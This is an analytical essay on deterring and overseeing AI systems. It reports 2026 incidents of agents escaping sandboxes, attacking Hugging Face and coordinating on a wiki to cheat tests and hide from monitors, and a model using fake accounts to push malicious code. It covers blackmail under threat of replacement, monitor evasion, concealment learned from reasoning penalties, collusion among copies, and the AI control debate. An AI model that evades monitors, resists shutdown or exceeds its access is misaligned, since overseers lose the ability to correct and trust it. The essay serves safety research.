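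The earlier deterrence formula can account for late detection and failure to respond. Let d be the chance that the overseer detects a violation in time and r the chance that it then responds effectively. If detection without a response does the opponent no harm, deterring it requires dr to exceed 1/(1 + b). When the penalty factor b is 1, dr must be above 50%. If an overseer detects 90% of violations in time but responds effectively to only half of those, dr is 45%. Perfect detection would raise dr only to 50%, so better monitoring alone can't deter this opponent. Responding effectively to 60% of detected violations would raise dr to 54%, which is enough.

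Iklé considered four kinds of consequence: world opinion, the political reaction in the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. b is positive only if the response leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. If the response only takes away what the violator hoped to gain, b is zero, and the violator would be deterred only if both detection and response were certain.

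Such a response often hurts the overseer too. After a violation, the overseer may prefer to protest and move on, and an opponent that expects this will take the threat less seriously. Inspection schedules have the same problem, because an overseer that has promised to inspect is better off skipping the inspection when the time comes.

In several of the cases described earlier, detection came early enough but the response was too weak. The Soviet Union kept the Krasnoyarsk radar for more than five years after the United States called it a violation, Russia deployed the 9M729 missile despite about three years of American complaints, and North Korea went on to test a bomb. The United States eventually responded to the 9M729 by leaving the treaty, which also freed Russia from limits that its officials disliked. In Iraq after 1991, by contrast, the threat of punishment was credible and seems to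 have deterred new weapons programmes.

These cases show that early detection doesn't guarantee compliance. But we can't tell from them how often fear of a strong response deters cheating, because a state that was deterred would not be among them.

### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI had trouble both detecting a problem in time and responding to it. On 20 July, it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour, on models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the two-week pause to strengthen and test its research environments and to monitor more of its work.

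It also set time limits for handling future alarms. Fortune (2026) reports that automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the work immediately.

The next known escape came on 20 September. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) describes how a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Detection was faster than the timetable required. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that the alarm came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff needed about two and a half more hours to end the run by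 hand.

The table shows what that failure could have meant for violations that cause irreversible harm at different speeds.

| Time until the harm is irreversible | If the shutdown had worked (about 18 minutes in all) | With the actual delay (about 2 hours 48 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Too late | Too late |
| 1 hour | In time | Too late |
| 22 hours | In time | In time |

The model contacted the chatbot while trying to answer a research question, so this isn't evidence that it opposed its overseers. A model that did oppose them could have used the same access more quickly and harmfully.

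From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more simulated attacks on the system. It also decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. The company also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

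A central system called Control Room now handles shutdowns. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is built to stop output even if Control Room itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice a problem or decide to act. If an alarm still took 15 minutes and the halt followed automatically, the whole process would take just under 16 minutes. That would be more than ten times faster than in September, but 15 of those minutes would be detection time, which a faster halt can't reduce.

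OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, similarly warns customers that an agent may have completed an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Cutting off internet access therefore probably protects better than the 35-second halt against harm that takes seconds.

Stopping the agent may not be enough, because the people it affected may also need to act. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. If it had, those patients would have lost three months in which to protect themselves.

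In another case, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki for about two months to share advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that their activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. Independent researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

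Agents in the Hugging Face attack also used a shared message board to coordinate cheating. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned about the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether a fuller response to one incident might have prevented the other.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Union's AI Act sets reporting deadlines, which are somewhat like the IAEA's timeliness goals. Developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived.

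### Reasons to explain a warning away

An alarm is rarely conclusive, and the people who decide what it means may have a lot to lose by taking it seriously. Halting a training run leaves expensive computers idle and gives rivals time to catch up. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are also heading towards stock market listings.

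Suppose an alarm goes off during a run, and halting the run would cost the developer $5 million. If the alarm is real and nobody acts, the damage will be $100 million, of which the developer will bear only $20 million. Halting saves the developer money if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 25%, but it is worthwhile for society as a whole above 5%. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore ignore alarms with a 5% to 25% chance of being real, even if it estimates the risk honestly. Wishful thinking would widen that gap.

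OpenAI's rule from August works against this by making a pause the default, so staff need evidence to keep going. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, applies the same idea to the start of the process. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But a default protects little if the people under pressure to continue also decide what counts as a false alarm or adequate documentation.

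Outside investigators could make that judgement more independent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week around the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for access and so have a reason not to push too hard.

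OpenAI paused twice, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the first pause. However, both pauses followed incidents in which its models had already reached the internet, and a subtler warning would have been easier to dismiss. In August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but it had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, so an outsider would need to examine the safeguards to know.

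### When delay helps

Oversight can also gain time by forcing a hostile system to wait or by giving developers a reason to pause. The extra time has no value if nobody uses it, and it can do harm if the system's advantage grows faster than the defences against it.

Suppose an agent needs an hour to do irreversible harm, and its overseers need 20 minutes to notice and stop it. A year later, the overseers have halved their time to 10 minutes, but newer agents work four times as fast and need only 15. The margin has fallen from 40 minutes to 5. If both trends continue for another year, the overseers will need 5 minutes and the agents less than 4, so the overseers will be too slow to prevent the harm even though they halved their response time each year.

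Pausing training avoids part of this problem because the paused model doesn't become more capable, so any improvement in the defences during the pause is a gain against that model. But a developer can use the time and still not fix enough. After OpenAI's first pause, the September escape exposed a gap that the new measures hadn't closed. A pause at one company also doesn't slow its rivals.

If countries agree to pause AI development, growth in computing power can weaken the agreement even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips. The gap between them stays the same, but a country that secretly resumed development would close it faster because it would have more computing power. In the main example, the trailing country starts six months behind its rival and would need 12 months to catch up in secret.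 After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months.

That leaves the other country less time to find the violation and respond. The intensity of monitoring needed to deter violations rises roughly in inverse proportion to the time available, so after two years it is about twice what it was at the start. The agreement can hold only while monitoring costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. In the example, that limit comes when the time to catch up falls to 6.89 months.

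| Conditions | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold even at the start |

Safety research helps because it gives both countries something to gain from the delay. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. The delay is useful here because researchers work during it, but the result assumes that research done on today's systems will still make later ones safer.

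The model's figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. They depend on assumptions, such as computing power doubling every six months and each country placing a fixed value on winning. The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. If the means of breaking a pause can keep growing, the overseer has to monitor more closely each year to maintain the same level of deterrence. Limiting the growth in chips would directly slow the rate at which a pause becomes easier to break, much as limits on centrifuges lengthen a state's nuclear breakout time.

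## How AI systems behave when they may be watched, and what they could lose

An overseer can respond to a violation only after it has begun, so it is better if the AI never attempts one. A system that behaves well when it thinks someone is watching avoids violations at those times, but this makes the overseer's observations a misleading guide to how it behaves when it thinks no one is watching.

Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule in 20% of tasks when it believes nobody is checking and in 1% when it believes someone is. If overseers visibly monitor 90% of its tasks, it breaks the rule in 2.9% of tasks overall, so monitoring prevents more than 85% of violations. But an overseer who assumed the monitored tasks were typical would estimate the rate at 1%, which is about a third of the overall rate and a twentieth of the rate in unmonitored tasks.

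Testing an AI system differs from monitoring its real work because researchers usually try to make tests harmless. Good behavior in a test therefore prevents no harm by itself and is useful only as evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere. That evidence is weaker if the system recognizes that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. This awareness could still deter violations if the system also suspected a test during real work, but only until it learned to tell tests from real work.

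### Believing that a scenario is real

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies where they could send emails on their own. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

The researchers then told the same model to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Anyone who saw only the second group would have underestimated the first group's rate by a factor of more than eight. However, the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so the comparison doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference. It may have been more likely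 to call the situation a test in runs where it was already inclined to behave well.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

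In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied simulated replicas of the exercise. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons didn't support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The belief may therefore have been partly an excuse. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other developers' models. They recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

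A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. An overseer who knows only that the model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether it would be more or less dangerous outside the test.

### Better results from a more suspicious model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in 96% of runs in a separate pre-release test by UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

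Suppose the 3.1% misconduct rate and the 96% suspicion rate came from the same test. The 3.1% alone would not show how often the model misbehaves when it suspects nothing. If suspicion made no difference, that rate would be about 3%. If suspicion suppressed all misconduct, it would all occur in the 4% of runs where the model suspected nothing, and the model would misbehave in about 78% of those runs.

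Researchers can narrow this range by looking inside the model. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript. Awareness of being in a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could try to suppress the internal signs of awareness and rerun the same scenarios. Unlike in the blackmail experiment, they would then decide which runs went in which group.

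Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in their investigations of the cybersecurity incident. According to XenoSpectrum, the two explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being tested. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar problem with alignment benchmarks in general, since training may simply have taught models to score well on them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

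### What monitors can still see

Even if tests can't establish how often a model will misbehave, monitors might catch it when it does. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading the second model's actions and written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that catching misbehavior this way is getting harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results.

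Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has little to read when a model can do this much without it. UK AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would hide something unprompted.

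In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A system working against its overseers would have no reason to refuse, so the 45% is a better guide to how the monitor would perform against one.

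If the monitor had caught the model in all the other attempts, it would have caught 55% of attempts by Mythos 5.2 and at least 85% by earlier models. The deterrence threshold is 1/(1 + b), so the penalty factor b would need to be above 0.82 to deter Mythos 5.2, whereas 0.18 would have been enough for the earlier models. Deterrence can therefore still work when monitoring gets worse, but the opponent needs to have more to lose.

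The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex steps. This suggests that stronger sandboxes can help both by making escape harder and by forcing the model to do more that a monitor can see. UK AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring a model's written reasoning as promising but fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why it is fragile. Models that are better at predicting text can also reason better without writing anything down, and further training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects this monitoring to become harder as models become more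 capable.

Telling a model about the monitor may also make the monitor less useful. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present, according to 凤凰网. In the inspection games described earlier, an overseer lost nothing by announcing its odds of inspecting, because an inspection still revealed any violation it covered. An AI developer that announces its monitoring might deter some violations but lose some of the evidence it needs to find the rest.

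### Penalties that teach concealment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident during training at Google. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, reached a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

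Suppose honest work on a difficult task scores 0.4 points on average, while a shortcut scores 1. A monitor deducts 3 points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, so a mentioned shortcut scores −2 and an unmentioned one still scores 1. The model therefore learns to stop mentioning shortcuts before it learns to stop taking them, even without any intent to deceive. Honest work would score best only if another check with the same penalty caught more than 20% of the unmentioned shortcuts.

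The same problem can arise whenever a developer uses its monitors' findings to retrain a model. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and the monitors detect 60% of those cases. If retraining eliminated all the misconduct they detected and nothing else, the model would still misbehave in 4% of tasks, but the monitors would detect none of it. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some monitors' findings out of training and using them only to estimate how often the model misbehaves.

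### What an AI has to lose

For an AI system, the equivalent of a fine could be withdrawal from use, tighter limits on what it can do, retraining that changes its goals, or the loss of a chance to act later. Whether any of these is a penalty depends on the system's goals and on what would have happened to it otherwise.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue option. The appeal of going rogue depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes the means and how much it dislikes failure. An overseer can therefore change the AI's decision without changing its goals, either by making rogue options less promising or by improving the alternative.

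Let S be the value to the AI of a successful violation, F the value of what happens if its overseers catch it, and N the value of complying. If c is the chance that they catch an attempt, compliance is better when

c > (S − N)/(S − F)

This is the threshold 1/(1 + b) again, with b = (N − F)/(S − N). The penalty, N − F, is how much worse getting caught is for the AI than complying, so even a severe consequence adds nothing to it if the AI expects the same consequence when it complies. In the table, S is 100 and F is 0.

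| What the AI expects if it complies | Value of complying | Catch probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, just as if it were caught | 0 | 100% |
| A 30% chance of succeeding later | 30 | 70% |
| Continued use, which it values half as much as success | 50 | 50% |
| Almost everything that success would bring | 95 | 5% |

Developers replace their models often. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A model that wanted to remain in use would have little reason to expect that it would, whatever it did, so the threat of withdrawal might barely affect it. It would have more to lose if it expected its successors to share its goals and thought that getting caught would lead the developer to train them differently. In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, however, the threat of replacement alone was enough to make several models resort to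 blackmail. A developer that plans to retire a model it doesn't trust should therefore remove the model's access before telling it.

The second row describes an AI that behaves well because it hopes for a better opportunity to act against its overseers. This hope does deter the AI, but it only postpones the violation. The delay gives the overseer time to improve its defences or discover the AI's goals, while the AI may gain access and trust. If the AI then learns that the opportunity will never come, it no longer gains anything by complying and may act at once, even with a poor chance of success.

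### Giving an AI something to lose

Some researchers propose making compliance more attractive to AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that people and a misaligned AI could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whichever choice the other makes, although both would prefer peace. An AI that can't own anything and can be switched off at will has little reason to trust people. Salib and Goldstein would give such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and either would lose those gains by attacking.

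This works only while the AI values future trade more than what it could take by force. An AI that expected to overpower people, or no longer needed anything from them, would have little to lose. Property would also give an AI resources it could use in a conflict. Human legislatures could repeal its rights, so it might not count on keeping them.

*Making Deals with Early Schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a more limited bargain with models that are misaligned but too weak to count on seizing power. A developer would offer such a model a later reward for revealing its misalignment or working honestly. The offer could be valuable even if few models accepted, because one honest admission might expose a problem the developer's tests had missed.

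The AI has reason to doubt the offer because it can't easily verify what the developer tells it and can't legally enforce a promise. Researchers also routinely put models in fictional scenarios, so the AI may mistake a genuine offer for another test. Suppose the reward would be worth 50 to the AI if it were certain to receive it. To deter a violation, the overseer would then need to catch half of all attempts. If the AI thinks there is only a 40% chance that the developer will keep its promise, the offer is worth 20 and the overseer has to catch 80%.

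Nardo's *Proposal for Making Credible Commitments to AIs* (2025) suggests that the developer make a contract with a human representative, promising to reward the AI. The representative could sue if the developer broke the promise. The AI would still have to trust the representative and believe that the contract existed. A public record of honesty towards AI systems might help, along with clear rules about when researchers may deceive them. Otherwise, each deceptive test could make later offers less believable, much as Iraq's false declarations made its later admissions suspect.

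The developer also has to be able to detect secret violations of a deal, or the AI can take the reward and cheat anyway. Deals therefore can't replace oversight, although they can lower the catch rate that oversight needs. Rewarding admissions of misalignment could also encourage a well-behaved model to make a false admission.

The reward must depend on what the AI does. If a developer promised to preserve every retired model however it behaved, the AI would have less to gain from a violation but no more to lose. For instance, if preservation is worth 30 to the AI, N and F both rise from 0 to 30. A successful attempt would then gain the AI 70 instead of 100, but the overseer would still have to catch every attempt to deter it completely.

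Carlsmith thinks controlling an AI's options is most promising for systems that aren't yet superintelligent. For superintelligent systems, he expects developers will probably also need a mature science of controlling an AI's motivations. Making a rogue option less likely to succeed could still affect whether a more capable system chooses it.

### Many copies of the same model

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once. If overseers catch each violation with a probability of only 5%, and the attempts are independent, they will catch at least one of fifty with a probability of

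1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance of catching a copy. Because the copies have the same underlying goals and abilities, the developer learns something about all of them by catching one. The developer can then withdraw every copy, which would be impossible with a human conspiracy whose members were still unknown.

However, if the copies try one after another, an average of 19 attempts will succeed before overseers catch one. If all fifty act at the same time, overseers will catch only two or three on average. The 92% chance of catching at least one is therefore reassuring only when each violation does limited harm. If a single success would cause irreversible harm, the first attempt has a 95% chance of causing it.

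An opponent that wanted to protect all its copies would also consider their combined risk of exposure. Fifty attempts carry a 92% risk, compared with 5% for one, so even weak oversight gives it reason to make fewer attempts and save them for valuable targets. As with sampled records, overseers should concentrate their checks on the most dangerous actions.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt. But copies of the same model are likely to try similar things, so a monitor that can't detect one attempt may miss them all. In every row of the table, the average chance of catching a single attempt is 5%, but the outcome of fifty attempts by the same method differs greatly from row to row.

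| How well the monitor recognises different methods | Chance of catching at least one of fifty attempts |
|---|---|
| It has an independent 5% chance every time | 92% |
| It never recognises half of methods and catches the others 10% of the time | 50% |
| It never recognises nine in ten methods and catches the others half the time | 10% |
| It always recognises one method in twenty and never the others | 5% |

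Attempts are also not independent if the copies communicate, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. A copy that escaped notice could then help the others do the same. Even without communication, copies that reason alike may all decide to act when they see the same opportunity.

The monitor may also be a copy of the model it is watching. If the model opposes its overseers, the two copies might collude, and adding more copies wouldn't help much. Carlsmith lists ways to make collusion harder, such as secretly giving the monitor artificial examples of bad conduct and checking that it reports them. He considers such methods useful for weaker systems but "extremely dicey" for superintelligent ones, which might find ways to collude that no trusted overseer could recognise. Combining monitors that fail for different reasons, such as a different developer's model, ordinary security software and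 human reviewers, would bring the chance of catching at least one attempt closer to the 92%.

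## The dispute over safety work that assumes a hostile model

Some researchers plan for the possibility that a developer's own AI will work against it. Their approach, usually called AI control, aims to keep AI systems from causing unacceptable harm even if they are misaligned and deliberately try to get around the safeguards. A developer that met this standard could prevent such harm without knowing its model's goals.

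Proponents think developers can do this for early transformative AI, the first systems capable enough to speed up research dramatically, without a fundamental breakthrough. They don't expect it to work for vastly superhuman systems. Control relies on trusted overseers, such as people and weaker AIs, whose abilities can't be too far behind those of the model they are checking. If the gap grows too wide, safety also depends on alignment, or giving the model acceptable goals.

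Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of control's main proponents, says control isn't a complete plan and isn't presented as one. Another supporter hopes it will keep working until developers have AIs that are trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research from people, but not yet superintelligent.

### Poor research instead of sabotage

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that control addresses only a small part of the danger. In his simplified model, early transformative AI is roughly as capable as people. Superintelligence comes later and by default kills humanity or permanently disempowers it, unless developers first solve alignment problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. The hope is that the early AI will help solve them.

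In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers typical, the early AI isn't hostile. The developer asks it how to align a superintelligence, and it produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The developer can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking disaster, and its safety team has only worked on weaker systems. The team believes it has solved the problem, the developer goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

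Wentworth describes several variations. The AI might flatter the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. The researchers might ask it to criticise its own proposal and receive persuasive arguments with fatal gaps. A large company might simplify a good solution until it stops working, or its leaders might want only the appearance of safety. In another, someone examines the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming, meaning deliberately working against its developers. Even if that conclusion is right, the AI's research may still be wrong.

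Adding more stages doesn't change his conclusion. Each generation of AI would have to help align the next, and poor work at any stage could make the whole process fail. He also doubts that lessons from controlling early systems will carry over to later ones. For instance, if a future model's reasoning resembled the records of an entire society, nobody could read more than a fraction of it, and what the model wrote might reveal little about what it would do.

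Wentworth accepts that the chance that early AI schemes successfully could be between 2% and 20%, but he thinks the risk from later systems is much larger.

In the discussion below his essay, Wentworth predicted that AIs would make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields while still producing slop about alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, and where work is hard to check, a model can learn to satisfy evaluators' predictable biases. Events in 2026 partly support his prediction. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but remained a poor judge of safety proposals, though AI agents did well at alignment research that benchmarks could measure.

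### Where Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He mainly argued that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research would reduce risk in many different circumstances. For example, an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control when they would otherwise have waited.

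He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although researchers had so far focused on preventing sudden catastrophes because these were simpler to study. In a later exchange, he suggested that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI were also scheming. This is plausible, because a hostile AI, unlike a merely incompetent one, can choose to make its mistakes where its overseers are least able to catch them. Wentworth replied that early AIs probably wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for this to be the main problem.

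Eight months after publishing the essay, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified the crux of their disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Wentworth has several reasons for his view. The AIs that matter most may arrive before there are huge numbers of systems as clever as the cleverest people. Such systems may not scheme by default, or may fail to cooperate with each other. Overseers may also be able to catch them just by reading their written reasoning. That looks less likely than it did in 2025, because UK AISI has found that such monitoring is getting harder. But models that are harder to monitor aren't necessarily scheming, so the central question remains open.

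A newer version of the dispute is about how often an AI would have to be hostile to be dangerous. RohanS (*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, 2026) is about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks there is an 80% chance that this will stay true through early superintelligence. He still thinks misaligned behaviour on the remaining inputs would create more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to him, thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, though rare lapses could make such AIs more likely.

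Rare hostility would be hard to find by testing. A model that turned hostile on one input in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but in ten million tasks it would turn hostile about 1,000 times. Overseers would have to be ready for a hostile model even if nearly all the behavior they saw was friendly.

### Putting numbers on the two stages

One reader of Wentworth's essay turned his model into a calculation and came to the opposite conclusion. The reader assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. An extra billion dollars spent on control would cut the first risk to 5%, while the same amount spent on alignment would cut the second to 98%. Humanity has to survive both stages, so the chances are:

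- With no extra spending, 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%.
- With a billion dollars for control, 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%.
- With a billion dollars for alignment, 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%.

The arithmetic is correct. The reader assumed that a billion dollars spent in either field adds one unit of "log-odds", which here means roughly doubling the odds of survival. Spending on control raises those odds from 9:1 to 19:1 in the first stage, and spending on alignment raises them from 1:99 to 1:49 in the second.

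The reader concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions of dollars, so the model doesn't count against control research. That follows if there is enough money for both. But Wentworth's argument is about priorities, and in this model alignment research gains 18 times as much as control research. If each further billion doubled the odds again, the first ten billion should all go to alignment.

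This ranking depends heavily on the risk from superintelligence. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra spending | With $1 billion for control | With $1 billion for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 2% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 89.1% |

Control does better than alignment research only when superintelligence is less dangerous than early AI, which Wentworth thinks is very unlikely. But the model assumes that control does nothing to reduce the later risk. If scheming AIs would otherwise sabotage alignment research, control helps in both stages. In the first row, control would have to raise the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1% to about 1.9% to match a billion dollars spent on alignment. Whether it could do that depends on how much early AIs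 would scheme, which is the crux of the dispute.

The assumption that a billion dollars changes the odds equally in both fields is also doubtful. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, another billion dollars spent on the problem might achieve very little. Control could then be the better investment even though it addresses a smaller risk.

### Small failures as warnings

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that control could make a catastrophe more likely. He expects control to make little difference if alignment is going well, but if it is going badly, control may mainly prevent moderately large accidents that would have served as warnings. He thinks society's many existing defences against a takeover would probably stop most of the AIs that control would stop, but only after those AIs had done some visible damage, which could persuade people to take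 much stronger action.

Kulveit doubts that incidents stopped inside a company would have the same effect, because the company might describe them vaguely and fix only the symptoms. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives his argument some support. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training, but the company did not confirm its agents' use of a German wiki until journalists had reported it.

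Suppose a visible accident has a 20% chance of making governments act, and that this would cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The accident then reduces the later risk by an average of one percentage point. If the accident has more than about a 1% chance of turning into a catastrophe itself, preventing the accident is safer. The threshold is lower if people also count the damage a smaller accident would do.

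The overseer can also preserve part of the warning by reporting the attempts it catches. If a well-documented attempt has a 5% chance of prompting the same action, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Some commenters on Wentworth's essay similarly argued that control produces evidence of bad intentions, though one worried that a company might keep using a model after catching it. An independent body that could publish the evidence would make the warning harder to ignore.

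Kulveit's argument also has implications that many of its supporters may not want. Alignment research prevents small failures too, so it could equally deprive the world of warnings. And if an escaped AI is a useful warning, developers seem to have a reason to release dangerous models for anyone to download. Someone could welcome only strange but harmless failures, but control mostly aims to prevent escapes.

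By November 2026, people were making the same objection to prosaic alignment, which uses existing training methods to make current models behave well. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises the objection that these methods won't work for superintelligence, but help companies release models sooner and make a warning less likely. In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), Halberstadt replies that companies without good methods would have too much money at stake to slow down, and would instead use crude tricks that seemed to work and then failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations.

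Halberstadt agrees that prosaic methods probably won't carry over to superintelligence. He hopes they will keep AI safe enough to do the alignment research, and points out that AI trained with these methods proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing too much harm. However, a computer can check every step of that proof. Halberstadt partly addresses this by asking theorists to break alignment into concrete mathematical problems. If they can't, Wentworth's objection still applies.

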